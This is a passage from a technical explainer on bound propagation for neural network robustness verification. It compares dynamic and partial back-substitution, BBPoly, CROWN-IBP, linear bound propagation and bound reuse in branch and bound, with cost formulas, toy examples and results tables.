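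How many rows a jump must remove depends strongly on the number of inputs. Suppose that all layers have N neurons, that the matrix still has all N rows, and that j affine layers remain. The savings exceed the cost if

η > N·s_0 / ((j − 1)·N + s_0)

With 500 neurons per layer and ten layers remaining, the jump must remove at least 203 of the 500 rows to save computation for a CIFAR10 image with 3,072 independent pixel values. The minimum is 75 rows for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and one row for a single input.

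Some realistic verification problems have a single input. A change in brightness, for example, adds the same number to every pixel, so one variable describes it completely. An extra affine layer in front of the network turns this variable into an image, so the variable becomes the network's only input. Each forward bound then has one coefficient instead of thousands, and both the forward pass and the jump take much less computation. The ordinary steps between hidden layers take as much computation as before, so removing a row from the matrix saves just as much there.

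The η neurons that the heuristic counts are already stable according to the interval check, so their rows could be removed from the matrix without a jump. The jump's benefit is the additional rows it removes, which the heuristic doesn't estimate. The heuristic can still be a useful guide if the jump settles more additional neurons at steps where the interval check settles many.

### What the experiments found

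Kouvaros and colleagues implemented standard and dynamic back-substitution in PyTorch and compared their running times on four networks. Two are pretrained image classifiers, ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters and ResNet34 with 21.8 million. They tested each on 50 randomly generated properties. The other two networks, TinyYOLO and a CIFAR10 network, come from the yearly verification competition and have 72 properties each. TinyYOLO is a 14-layer object detector with 92,000 parameters, and the CIFAR10 network has eight layers and 363,000 parameters.

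The perturbations were changes in brightness for the first three networks and *bias fields* for the CIFAR10 network. A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across the image, described by a few coefficients. The table shows the change in running time with dynamic back-substitution, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
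| ResNet34 | −1.4% | −5.1% | −23.9% | −35.4% |
| ResNet18 | −2.3% | −16.2% | −37.9% | −38.6% |
| TinyYOLO | not tested | −4.5% | −51.3% | −1.9% |
| CIFAR10, bias fields | +18.2% | −16.0% | −4.2% | 0% |

For the two smaller networks, the method helps most at a middle value of ε. At large ε few neurons are stable, so the checks take time but identify few neurons to drop. At small ε the forward pass probably settles most neurons before back-substitution begins, so few rows are left to remove. On the ResNets the gains persist down to the smallest ε. Kouvaros and colleagues attribute this to the ResNets' depth and size, which make the forward bounds looser and leave more neurons for the later checks to settle.

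The competition itself used ε = 0.06 for the bias fields, and there dynamic back-substitution was 10% slower than the standard method. The gain of 51% on TinyYOLO, which is a speedup of about two, also appeared at only one of the four values tested. (At ε = 0.000001 the difference was below 1%.)

In an ablation without the heuristic, the method attempted a jump at every step. The best improvement on ResNet18 fell from 39% to 9%. ResNet34 lost its speedup and was up to 1.3% slower than with standard back-substitution, and the bias-field network was no faster at any ε. But the heuristic also takes time. At the two largest values of ε for bias fields, the method was 18% and 10% slower than standard back-substitution with the heuristic, and 10% and 8% slower without it, respectively.

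The cost formula does not explain why the heuristic matters so much for brightness changes. With one input, a jump takes about as many multiply-adds as the interval check that decides whether to make it, so jumping at every step should add little time. The extra time probably comes from operations the formula omits, such as moving and rebuilding large matrices.

Kouvaros and colleagues also added the method to Venus, a complete verifier. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, Venus splits the problem into smaller ones and computes new bounds for each. With this splitting, Venus proved 68 of the 72 bias-field properties at ε = 0.01, whereas a single round of back-substitution proved none. At the smaller values of ε, a single round proved all 72.

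In Venus, dynamic back-substitution reduced the running time on bias fields by 16.5% at ε = 0.001 and changed it by about 3% or less at the other values of ε. On ResNet18, the largest reduction was at ε = 0.00001, where the paper reports 27% but its running times give 25%. The mismatch is larger at ε = 0.0001, where the paper reports 7% but the times give 19%. The result at the smallest ε excludes five cases in which splitting ran out of memory.

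Timeouts reduce the relative speedup because a query that reaches the time limit takes equally long with either method. The paper gives a single count of verified and timed-out queries for both versions, so these experiments show faster runs but no additional verified queries.

None of the experiments test the usual robustness question, in which every pixel can vary independently and for which the cost formula predicts the smallest benefit. Kouvaros and colleagues believe they are the first to use ReLU stability to speed up this type of analysis, but GPUPoly was already removing rows during back-substitution in 2021. The experiments don't include a version that removes rows using the interval check alone, so it is unclear how much the jump adds to GPUPoly's simpler check.

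## What is lost by stopping before the input?

Dropping stable neurons doesn't reduce the work for unstable ones, whose rows must still be carried back to the input. These rows account for most of the work when most neurons are unstable. *Partial back-substitution* stops every run after at most k affine layers, whether or not the neuron is stable, and inserts the concrete bounds of the neurons it has reached. An unstable neuron may therefore get a wider, less precise interval than a complete run would give it.

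Stopping before the input dates back to the DeepPoly paper, which briefly mentions two ways to trade precision for speed. A verifier can run complete back-substitution for only some of the neurons, or it can stop at a chosen layer and use the concrete bounds there. Stopping early changes how the cost grows with depth only if the stopping layer moves with the starting layer. If every run ended at layer 5, a run from layer 34 would still have to cross 28 layers.

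### Why the result stays valid, and what it costs

For an upper bound, each substitution replaces a term with one that is at least as large for every input in the box. The linear bound therefore holds at every step, and it still holds after intervals are inserted if those intervals are valid. The first layer's intervals are computed directly from the input box, and each later layer uses only lines and intervals from earlier layers, so the intervals are valid at every layer. A looser interval gives a looser ReLU line, but that line still bounds the ReLU.

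A complete run from layer ℓ needs ℓ − 1 matrix products. With the limit, it needs k or ℓ − 1, whichever is smaller. For a network with more than k affine layers, this adds up to

kn − k(k + 1)/2

products of N³ multiply-adds each. For a fixed k the cost is O(nN³), so doubling the depth roughly doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. With k = 4, a 34-layer network needs 126 products instead of 561. A six-layer network needs 14 instead of 15, so a limit of four steps is hardly worth having there.

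The last run, which bounds the property itself, can be exempted from the limit. This adds little work because, as Müller and colleagues point out, hidden convolutional layers typically have orders of magnitude more neurons than the output layer. In a 34-layer network with ten outputs and 500 neurons in every other layer, with a limit of four steps, letting the last run continue to the input adds only about half a percent to the total work.

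### Which cancellations go missing

Inserting intervals lets every neuron in the layer take its worst value independently of the others. If two of them cannot reach those values on the same input, the bound is too loose, and only further substitution can reveal the conflict. The toy network shows this for different limits, with the best candidate kept in each run and ties between slopes going to slope 1 as before:

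| Affine layers crossed, at most | Upper bound of x7 | Upper bound of x11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 (complete) | 3 | 5.5 |
| True maximum | 2 | 5 |

With a limit of one, the run for x11 ends at 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2. Both x5 and x6 have the interval [0, 2], so the bound is 6. But, as in the run for x7, no input gives both neurons the value 2. In the complete run, x5 contributes +0.75·x2 and x6 contributes −0.25·x2. These terms partly cancel, leaving x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 and a bound of 5.5. The bound reflects a conflict like this only if the run continues back to the neurons that cause it.

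Stopping early can also loosen the bounds in later layers. Suppose again that the network subtracts 3.5 from x7 to get a neuron z before the next ReLU. A complete run proves that z is always off. A run that stops at x5 and x6 gives z the interval [−3.5, 0.5], so z counts as unstable and its ReLU gets the upper line 0.125·z + 0.4375, although the output is always 0. Later runs substitute that line or use the interval it is based on. In a deep network with a small k, each layer's bounds depend on intervals from a few layers earlier, which depend on still earlier ones, so the slack can build up with depth even though k stays the same.

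### Inserting lines instead of intervals

A run that stops early can keep some of the relations between neurons if it inserts linear bounds instead of numbers. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a family of such methods, called Relaxed-CROWN-v. Each method stores the bounds it computes for a layer as linear functions of the network's inputs. A run for a later layer goes back at most v layers and then inserts these stored functions, choosing the lower or upper one by the sign of each coefficient. If the layer has no more than v layers before it, the run goes to the input as usual.

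This formalizes partial back-substitution but changes the last step. The final bounds are all in terms of the inputs, so input terms can still cancel. For x7, v = 1 already gives the bound x1 + 2, which evaluates to 3, whereas inserting the intervals of x3 and x4 gives 4. For x11, v = 1 gives 6, and v = 2 gives 5.5, the same as complete back-substitution.

For fixed v, the number of products grows linearly with depth, as it does with interval insertion, but the stored functions take up memory because each has one coefficient per input. Lyu and colleagues concentrate on v = 1, which amounts to a forward pass with linear bounds. On a small MNIST classifier, this took 0.027 seconds per image on a GPU, compared with 0.25 seconds for CROWN. They also prove that its output bounds lie between those of interval propagation and CROWN in tightness, provided every unstable ReLU gets the lower line 0.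 The theorem does not rank intermediate values of v.

### BBPoly's blocks and summaries

In BBPoly, Zhong and colleagues limit the number of steps and make each step longer. They divide the network into blocks of σ affine layers, with σ = 3 in most of their experiments. A block's *summary* gives a lower and an upper linear bound for each neuron in its last layer, in terms of the neurons in its first layer.

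Producing a summary takes no extra work, because the run that bounds the block's last layer has to pass the block's first layer anyway. BBPoly stores the run's linear bounds at that point. In the toy network, the layers from the inputs to x7 and x8 can form a block. Its summary is the set of bounds over x1 and x2 from the complete runs, such as x7 ≤ x1 + 2 and x8 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.

A later run that arrives at x7 and x8 inserts these bounds and is at the inputs after one jump. In general, a jump replaces the σ products for a block with a single one. (A summary has separate coefficients for lower and upper bounds, so a jump can take somewhat more computation than crossing an ordinary affine layer.)

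Each block ends at an affine layer, and the next one starts from the ReLU outputs behind it. Zhong and colleagues chose this because the lower line of a ReLU is often 0. A coefficient multiplied by such a line becomes 0 before the jump, which leaves less to multiply. In residual networks, BBPoly uses the network's residual blocks, each containing the layers that a skip connection skips.

A jump counts as one step toward the limit τ, as does crossing a single layer. Four steps can therefore cover up to four blocks, or twelve layers when σ = 3. The limit does not apply to the last layer of a block until its back-substitution reaches the start of the block, because BBPoly would otherwise have no summary to store.

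BBPoly has a second mode, in which summaries refer to the network's inputs instead of the block's first layer. The run from a block's last layer goes back to the start of the block and then inserts the previous block's summary, which is already in terms of the inputs. Every run therefore goes through only the layers in its own block before one substitution takes it to the inputs, so the time complexity is O(nN³) without a step limit. This is close to Relaxed-CROWN, except that BBPoly inserts stored bounds only at block boundaries.

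The following table counts matrix products for the different schemes. The block schemes have σ = 3 and no step limit.

| Affine layers | Complete | At most 4 layers | Block summaries | Summaries over the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 17 | 136 | 58 | 56 | 30 |
| 34 | 561 | 126 | 209 | 64 |

Block summaries alone still grow quadratically, since a deeper network has more blocks to jump across.

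Summaries also save memory. Once a block has its summary, BBPoly can discard the linear bounds of the layers inside it. When the summaries are expressed in terms of the input, it can also discard all earlier summaries. For one image on a ResNet18, memory use in this mode peaked at 11.4 GB, compared with 20.6 GB for DeepPoly.

### Where x11 loses half a unit

With the block summary, the upper bound of x11 is 6 instead of 5.5, because the summary fixes the bounding lines for x6 before the two occurrences of x6 can cancel. We can calculate this loss of precision exactly.

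Suppose that a neuron z enters an upper bound with coefficient p through one path and −q through another, where p and q are positive. Let U and L be its upper and lower lines. Layer-by-layer substitution first adds the coefficients and then inserts one line, giving (p − q)·U if p is larger and (p − q)·L if q is larger. Separate summaries give p·U − q·L. The difference is

min(p, q) · (U − L)

which is the part of the coefficient that should have cancelled, multiplied by the gap between the lines.

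For x6, p is 1 and q is 0.5. The gap is (0.5·x4 + 1) − x4 = 1 − 0.5·x4, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.25·x4. In terms of the inputs, the complete bound is x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 and the bound from the summary is 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5. Both are largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where x4 is 0 and the loss is 0.5.

The jump does not improve this bound, because inserting the intervals of x9 and x10 immediately also gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

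By the same formula, summaries lose little when few neurons are unstable, because the two lines of a stable neuron coincide and it adds nothing to the loss. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable, while most neurons in a network trained with interval bounds were always off. Summaries should therefore lose much more on the normally trained network.

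### Can a jump be free?

An affine neuron has a single exact formula, so the gap between its bounds is zero and skipping it loses no precision. SkipPoly, a variant of DeepPoly introduced in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, uses this to write a ReLU's linear bounds in terms of the neurons two layers back. For x5 it stores x1 + x2 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, whereas DeepPoly would write the bounds in terms of x3. One back-substitution step then crosses both the ReLU layer and the affine layer before it.

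SkipPoly still adds up the different occurrences of a ReLU neuron before choosing a line, so no cancellation is lost. It also continues to the input, so it regroups the steps and is not a form of partial back-substitution. It matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks in the experiments, but it was as fast or faster on only 16. On the largest network, a batch of ten images took 92 seconds with SkipPoly and 52 seconds with DeepPoly.

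The same experiments include ReuseCert, which stores bounds from earlier back-substitution runs and reuses them in later layers. It took only 25 seconds on that batch and was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but its mean precision was 53%, against 74% for DeepPoly. Using finished bounds to jump across unstable ReLUs can therefore lose much precision on ordinary benchmark networks.

### What BBPoly achieved in 2021

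Zhong and colleagues tested BBPoly on a CPU with 100 images per dataset. They turned off the step limit for the fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks, so the results for these networks measure the loss from jumps, not from stopping at a hidden layer. The table shows the number of images proved robust and the average time per image for some of their settings.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | Block summaries | Summaries over the input |
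|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 48,064 neurons | 0.12 | 93 (34 s) | 92 (19 s) | 91 (18 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,544 neurons | 0.12 | 96 (134 s) | 96 (75 s) | 95 (74 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,544 neurons | 0.16 | 28 (149 s) | 10 (85 s) | 6 (83 s) |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, 62,464 neurons | 0.008 | 24 (91 s) | 21 (42 s) | 21 (38 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 0.03 | 49 (9.5 s) | 38 (7.5 s) | 37 (7.4 s) |
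| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.01 | 67 (3.6 s) | 18 (3.2 s) | 12 (3.1 s) |

On the convolutional networks, block summaries took about half as long as DeepPoly, roughly in line with the drop in product count from 15 to 9 for six layers. They usually lost a few images at most, but the loss could grow quickly with ε. On the larger MNIST network, they lost no images at ε = 0.12, four at 0.14 and 18 at 0.16. This is consistent with the formula, because a larger box makes more neurons unstable and widens the gap between their lines.

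The nine-layer network fared worst, losing almost three quarters of its proofs at ε = 0.01 for a 12% reduction in time. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to summaries that describe the relationship between the start and end of a block too imprecisely. The six-layer network lost only one of 98 proofs at the same ε, but the two networks also differ in width, so depth may not be the only reason for the gap.

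With larger blocks, BBPoly verified more images on the nine-layer network, 29 with four layers per block and 37 with five. The time hardly changed because blocks of three, four and five layers need similar numbers of products on this network (18, 18 and 20). A complete analysis needs 36, twice as many as blocks of three, so the small time saving from using blocks probably reflects overheads that matter more when the matrices are narrow.

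For the residual networks, Zhong and colleagues compared block summaries and a four-step limit with summaries over the input. All three networks were trained with DiffAI, and ε was 8/255.

| Network | Correctly classified images | Block summaries, 4 steps | Summaries over the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 41 | 35 proved, 67 min | 36 proved, 29 min |
| ResNet18 | 46 | 29 proved, 54 min | 29 proved, 16 min |
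| ResNet34 | 39 | 21 proved, 42 min | 22 proved, 22 min |

Summaries over the input proved more images and took less time, although the difference in proofs is only two images out of 126. One likely reason for the shorter times is that the matrices are smaller. The input has 3,072 values, while a layer of the 18-layer networks has about 31,000 neurons on average, so jumping to the input takes less computation than jumping to another hidden layer.

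The precision lost on these networks is unknown because DeepPoly finished none of the images within the three-hour limit. On the ResNet18 image at ε = 0.002, DeepPoly took 29 hours, while BBPoly with summaries over the input took 22 minutes.

### Do the last steps matter less?

Zhong and colleagues justify the step limit with a separate experiment on eight networks with six or nine layers. They varied the maximum number of steps and measured the average width of the output neurons' intervals. The width shrank as the limit rose, but by less with each additional step.

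That only weakly supports a limit. The networks are shallow, so the experiment does not show how a limit of four steps affects a network with 34 layers. The averages also combine different images, output neurons and values of ε, and the largest ε, which has the widest intervals, may dominate them. Most importantly, a narrower interval is only a rough indication of whether a proof will succeed. A proof of robustness requires the lower bound of a difference between two outputs to be above zero, and a small improvement in the last step can be enough to raise it above zero.

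*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* tests this more directly. It defines DeepPoly_p, which stops back-substitution after p layers, and measures precision and running time for every p from 0 to the length of the network. Precision generally kept improving as p rose on networks with standard training, but on PGD-trained networks it improved at first and then levelled off, so the later steps added running time without improving precision. The pattern was the same for fully connected and convolutional networks. Most of the benchmark networks are again fairly shallow, and the six it examines most closely have three to six layers.

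### Choosing the depth during the analysis

If the useful depth depends on how a network was trained, a fixed limit like DeepPoly_p's will be too short for some networks and longer than necessary for others. A verifier could instead determine during each run whether to continue back-substitution, perhaps separately for each neuron. Zhong and colleagues leave a simpler version of this, choosing block sizes dynamically, to future work.

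Among recent methods, the dynamic back-substitution of Kouvaros and colleagues comes closest to trading precision for time, but it shortens only the runs of stable neurons and so loses no precision. To make that trade sensibly, a verifier would need to estimate how much the remaining steps could tighten a bound and whether the improvement would affect the final proof.

Such shortcuts are also less necessary than when BBPoly appeared. With Scepter, Singh and colleagues completed the full DeepPoly analysis of ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, about three times as many as the largest network in the BBPoly experiments.

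## When are cheaper bounds for the hidden layers enough?

Partial back-substitution shortens every run. A verifier can save more computation by using back-substitution only for the output and getting the hidden layers' concrete bounds from a method that needs less computation. The output run still goes all the way to the input, so terms can cancel there as usual. Precision is lost because looser hidden bounds make the ReLU lines looser.

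### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP computes the hidden-layer bounds with interval bound propagation. Zhang and colleagues designed it for training, which recomputes the bounds for every image at every step. The interval pass tracks the midpoint and half-width of each neuron's interval. At an affine layer, it multiplies the midpoints by the weights and the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights, so it takes about as long as two forward passes.

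The backward pass starts with one row for each of the n_L outputs. Crossing an affine layer takes n_L·N² multiply-adds, and there are n − 1 layers to cross, which gives

(n − 1)·n_L·N²

or O(n·n_L·N²), compared with O(n²N³) for back-substitution from every layer. With 34 layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs, the omitted runs would take 800 times as many multiply-adds as the output run. With 1,000 outputs, the factor would be only 8.

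### Linear bounds that run forward

Intervals don't capture relations between neurons. The one-step case of Relaxed-CROWN, which Lyu and colleagues call *linear bound propagation* (LBP), keeps some of these relations by storing each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs.

Each layer's coefficient matrix has one column per input, so with n_0 inputs the pass takes O(n·n_0·N²) multiply-adds. This is CROWN-IBP's formula with the number of inputs in place of the number of outputs, and an image classifier usually has far more inputs than outputs.

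Lyu and colleagues also define *CROWN-LBP*, which uses LBP for the hidden layers and back-substitution for the output. The counts below are for a CIFAR10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, six hidden layers of 500 neurons each, and ten outputs.

| Method | Hidden bounds | Output bounds | Multiply-adds per bound direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | intervals | 2.8 million |
| CROWN-IBP | intervals | back-substitution | 31 million |
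| LBP | forward linear | forward linear | 3.9 billion |
| CROWN-LBP | forward linear | back-substitution | 3.9 billion |
| CROWN | back-substitution | back-substitution | 5.1 billion |

LBP saves only a quarter of the work here because the input is six times as wide as a hidden layer. A dense implementation may lose even that saving because it multiplies the positive and negative weights separately.

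LBP is more useful when the hidden layers are wider than the input. For a CIFAR10 image and a layer of 65,536 neurons, the LBP matrix takes 0.8 GB in single precision, compared with 17 GB for a dense matrix between two such layers. CROWN-IBP's ten rows for the same layer take 2.6 MB. But for a 224 × 224 colour image, the LBP matrix would take 39 GB. Lyu and colleagues developed LBP because CROWN needed more than 12 GB for one CIFAR10 image on a four-layer convolutional network.

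### How tight are the results?

The toy network shows what each method can miss. In this section, we choose slope 0 when slopes tie. The second row of the table is for a different output, the ReLU of x7 − 3.5, which is always 0.

| Upper bound of | IBP | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x11 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| ReLU(x7 − 3.5) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For x11, CROWN-IBP matches CROWN. The interval of x7 is too wide, but it still shows that x7 is never negative, and the interval of x8 is exact, so both ReLUs get the same lines as in a complete analysis. LBP is half a unit looser, as BBPoly's summaries were, because it chooses lines for x6 too early.

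For the second output, the order reverses and LBP gives a tighter bound than CROWN-IBP. LBP's bound on x7 is tight enough to show that the ReLU is always off. CROWN-IBP's interval bound is too loose to show this, so the ReLU gets a loose upper line that the output run cannot tighten.

The theorem that places LBP between IBP and CROWN in tightness also covers CROWN-IBP and CROWN-LBP. When every unstable ReLU gets the lower line 0, CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as LBP and CROWN-IBP but no tighter than CROWN, and CROWN-IBP is at least as tight as IBP. Neither LBP nor CROWN-IBP is always tighter than the other.

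On the small MNIST classifier mentioned earlier, which had ordinary training, Lyu and colleagues measured these times per image for all five methods:

| IBP | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 s | 0.011 s | 0.027 s | 0.032 s | 0.25 s |

Adding back-substitution for the output took only 0.005 seconds with either kind of hidden-layer bounds. CROWN took about eight times as long as CROWN-LBP and 23 times as long as CROWN-IBP. Lyu and colleagues describe LBP and CROWN as several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP on an ordinary network, so linear bounds are well worth the extra time there.

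### Why intervals fail on ordinary networks

Interval propagation can make bounds wider by a constant factor every few layers. Let u = x1 + x2 + 2 and v = x1 − x2 + 2, with both inputs in [−1, 1] as before. Both neurons lie in [0, 4], so their ReLUs change nothing. If the next layer computes u + v − 1, the x2 terms cancel and leave 2·x1 + 3, which lies in [1, 5]. Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation and gives [−1, 7], which is twice as wide.

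If more layers of sums and differences follow, with constants that keep every ReLU on, each further pair of layers doubles the error again. After ten layers, the intervals are 32 times too wide. LBP and back-substitution would both account for the cancellation and get the exact range.

The interval [−1, 7] also makes a stable ReLU look unstable, so CROWN-IBP's output run has to use a looser line there. *CROWN BaB* likewise says that hidden-layer bounds that aren't tight enough often make the output bounds loose, particularly in deeper networks.

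### Why they can suffice after interval training

A network can be trained to avoid this problem. IBP training computes the loss from interval bounds, so weights that make the intervals too wide increase the loss. Lyu and colleagues found that most neurons in the resulting networks are always off. These neurons output 0 under every method and pass on no perturbation, so tighter methods have little to improve.

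CROWN can even do worse than IBP on these networks. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and compared the *verified error*, the percentage of test images for which a method cannot prove that the network gives the correct label throughout the box.

| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% |
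| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% |

Lyu and colleagues trace this to the lower lines. They show that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which every bounding line is flat. For an unstable ReLU, the flat lines are 0 and u. CROWN's sloped upper line is never above u, so it is at least as tight as the flat one. But CROWN chooses its lower line by area, and when it chooses slope 1, the line is negative for negative inputs, where the flat line is 0. This happened to x8 in the original toy calculation, where slope 1 led to [−3, 3] at the input although intervals alone gave [−2, 2].

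They tested this on a larger CIFAR10 network that they had trained with IBP. The table shows verified errors at ε = 8/255.

| Lower line of unstable ReLUs | IBP | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slope 0 or 1, chosen by area | 70.10% | 85.66% | 100% | 99.99% |
| always 0 | 70.10% | 70.01% | 70.05% | 69.98% |

With the lines chosen by area, the average lower bound on the margin between the correct label and the others was 2.1 for IBP, −12 for CROWN-IBP and about −246,000 for LBP. LBP probably did so much worse than CROWN-IBP because it uses the unsuitable lines in every hidden layer, and each layer's looser bounds affect the lines of the next. CROWN-IBP uses them only in the output run. A verifier can also avoid being worse than IBP by computing the IBP bounds as well and keeping the tighter ones, since both are valid.

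With the lower line fixed at 0, even CROWN-LBP improved on IBP by only 0.12 percentage points. CROWN itself did not fit in the GPU's 12 GB of memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU, so Lyu and colleagues left it out.

However, lower lines of 0 are not a good choice in general. On the ordinary MNIST classifier, the lines chosen by area usually gave tighter bounds.

Linear bounds sometimes help even after interval training. Lyu and colleagues also trained networks with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0. CROWN-LBP reduced the verified error from 52.0% to 47.3% on the network for ε = 2/255, but only from 69.1% to 68.5% on the network for ε = 8/255.

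Training for interval bounds also reduces accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments at ε = 8/255, IBP-trained CIFAR10 networks misclassified between 49% and 59% of the unmodified test images, depending on how much weight the loss gave to ordinary accuracy. Training with CROWN-IBP reduced both this error and the verified error at each of these settings. It gradually replaced the CROWN-IBP bounds in the loss with interval bounds, so the final networks could still be verified with IBP alone. At ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept the backward pass throughout training and also used it for the final verification. The verified error was 46%, compared with 55% for IBP training with the same loss weights.

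### Reusing hidden bounds after a split

If the bounds are too loose for a proof, *branch and bound* splits the problem into subproblems and analyses each one separately. The verifier can cut the input box in two, or it can split the inputs by whether they make a chosen unstable neuron positive or negative. On each side of a neuron split, that neuron's ReLU is exactly linear. The verifier splits again any subproblem it still cannot prove.

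The hidden bounds of the original problem remain valid after a split, because each subproblem contains only some of the original inputs. A verifier can therefore compute them once and then run back-substitution only from the output. On the CIFAR10 classifier from the cost table, carrying one output row to the input takes 2.8 million multiply-adds per direction, and a complete analysis takes about as many multiply-adds as 1,800 such runs. The first analysis therefore accounts for most of the computation when there are only a few subproblems, but very little of it when there are millions. In that case, it can be worth spending more time at the start to get tighter hidden bounds.

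Reusing stored hidden bounds can make additional splits necessary. Suppose the verifier splits the toy network at x4 and considers the side where x4 ≤ 0. There x6 = 0, so x7 and x8 both equal x5, and z = x9 − x10 is 0. If the verifier recomputed the hidden bounds, it would find that x8 lies in [0, 2], so its ReLU is stable, and could prove z = 0. With the stored interval [−2, 2], the ReLU still has the upper line 0.5·x8 + 1, and the verifier proves only z ≥ −1. If the property requires z > −0.5, the verifier has to split again at x8, after which it succeeds on both sides.

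β-CROWN, the method that many of these verifiers use, adds the condition x4 ≤ 0 to the linear bound with an adjustable multiplier, so the output run can take the split into account. It could do the same for every hidden neuron. But hidden neurons typically outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, and Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe the computation as prohibitively expensive in practice.

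### Cheaper updates

Clip-and-Verify updates the hidden bounds without running back-substitution again. It reuses linear bounds from an earlier analysis, which bound each hidden neuron in terms of the input. A split then gives a linear condition on the input, which the method can use in two ways.

*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all inputs satisfying the condition, then evaluates the stored linear bounds over the new box. For example, the condition x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0 requires x1 ≤ 0, because x2 is at least −1, and x2 ≤ 0 for the same reason, which leaves a quarter of the original box. With several conditions, the method clips the original box by each one separately and keeps the tightest limits.

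*Complete clipping* minimizes or maximizes a neuron's stored linear bound over the inputs that satisfy the condition. With one condition, the method has a single multiplier to choose, and it can find the best value exactly by sorting the points where a coefficient changes sign. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives valid bounds but not always the tightest ones.

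On the toy network, the condition x4 ≤ 0 means x1 ≤ x2. The smallest box that contains these inputs is the original one, so relaxed clipping leaves the bounds unchanged. The stored lower bound of x8 is −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1. Its minimum is −2 on the box but −1 where x1 ≤ x2, so complete clipping raises the lower bound of x8 to −1. Recomputing the layer would raise it to 0. Clipping doesn't reach 0 because the stored bound still uses the old upper line for x6, although x6 is now known to be 0.

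In return, clipping is much faster. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing the hidden bounds takes 10 seconds per subproblem and inserting a new box into the stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds.

They tested both methods on three competition benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by splitting the input box. The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties proved.

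| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142 million, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so the hardware may have been different. Of the two kinds of clipping, the one with tighter bounds always needed fewer subproblems but wasn't always faster. On nn4sys, complete clipping needed 20% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long.

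Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN with and without clipping on the same hardware, using benchmarks with neuron splits. Clipping increased the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on a Tiny ImageNet benchmark.

PREMAP2 goes further and recomputes some of the hidden bounds after each split. It solves a related problem, estimating what share of the inputs in a region satisfies a property (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*). For the input and the layers before the split neuron, PREMAP2 tightens intervals with essentially the same formula as relaxed clipping. For the later layers, it computes new linear bounds but skips the slow optimization that β-CROWN would perform. On the toy network, these new linear bounds would show that x8 is never negative.

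In tests on three image datasets, Björklund and colleagues found that better rules for choosing which neuron to split helped most. Tighter hidden bounds had only a minor effect because the time spent computing them offset part of the gain, especially on convolutional networks. They suggest turning the update off for larger networks. The two projects solve different problems, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with recomputing hidden bounds taking much longer than reusing stored ones.

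### What verifiers do by default

auto_LiRPA, the library of bound computations behind alpha-beta-CROWN, offers all the main options: IBP, forward and backward linear bounds, and combinations such as CROWN-IBP. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the default when optimizing slopes or split multipliers is to optimize only the last layer's bounds and keep the hidden ones fixed. Zhou and colleagues describe the same practice in existing branch-and-bound verifiers, which compute the hidden bounds at the start, for example with α-CROWN, and then concentrate on the output. Clip-and-Verify is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN as well.

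Verifiers therefore usually do the slow hidden-layer analysis once per problem and reuse it for the subproblems. Interval bounds alone remain an option for networks trained to suit them. auto_LiRPA also defaults to choosing the lower lines of unstable ReLUs adaptively, as CROWN does, so a user who wants plain CROWN-IBP bounds on an IBP-trained network should probably select the setting that fixes these lines at 0.

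## How does GPUPoly exploit the structure of convolutional and residual networks?

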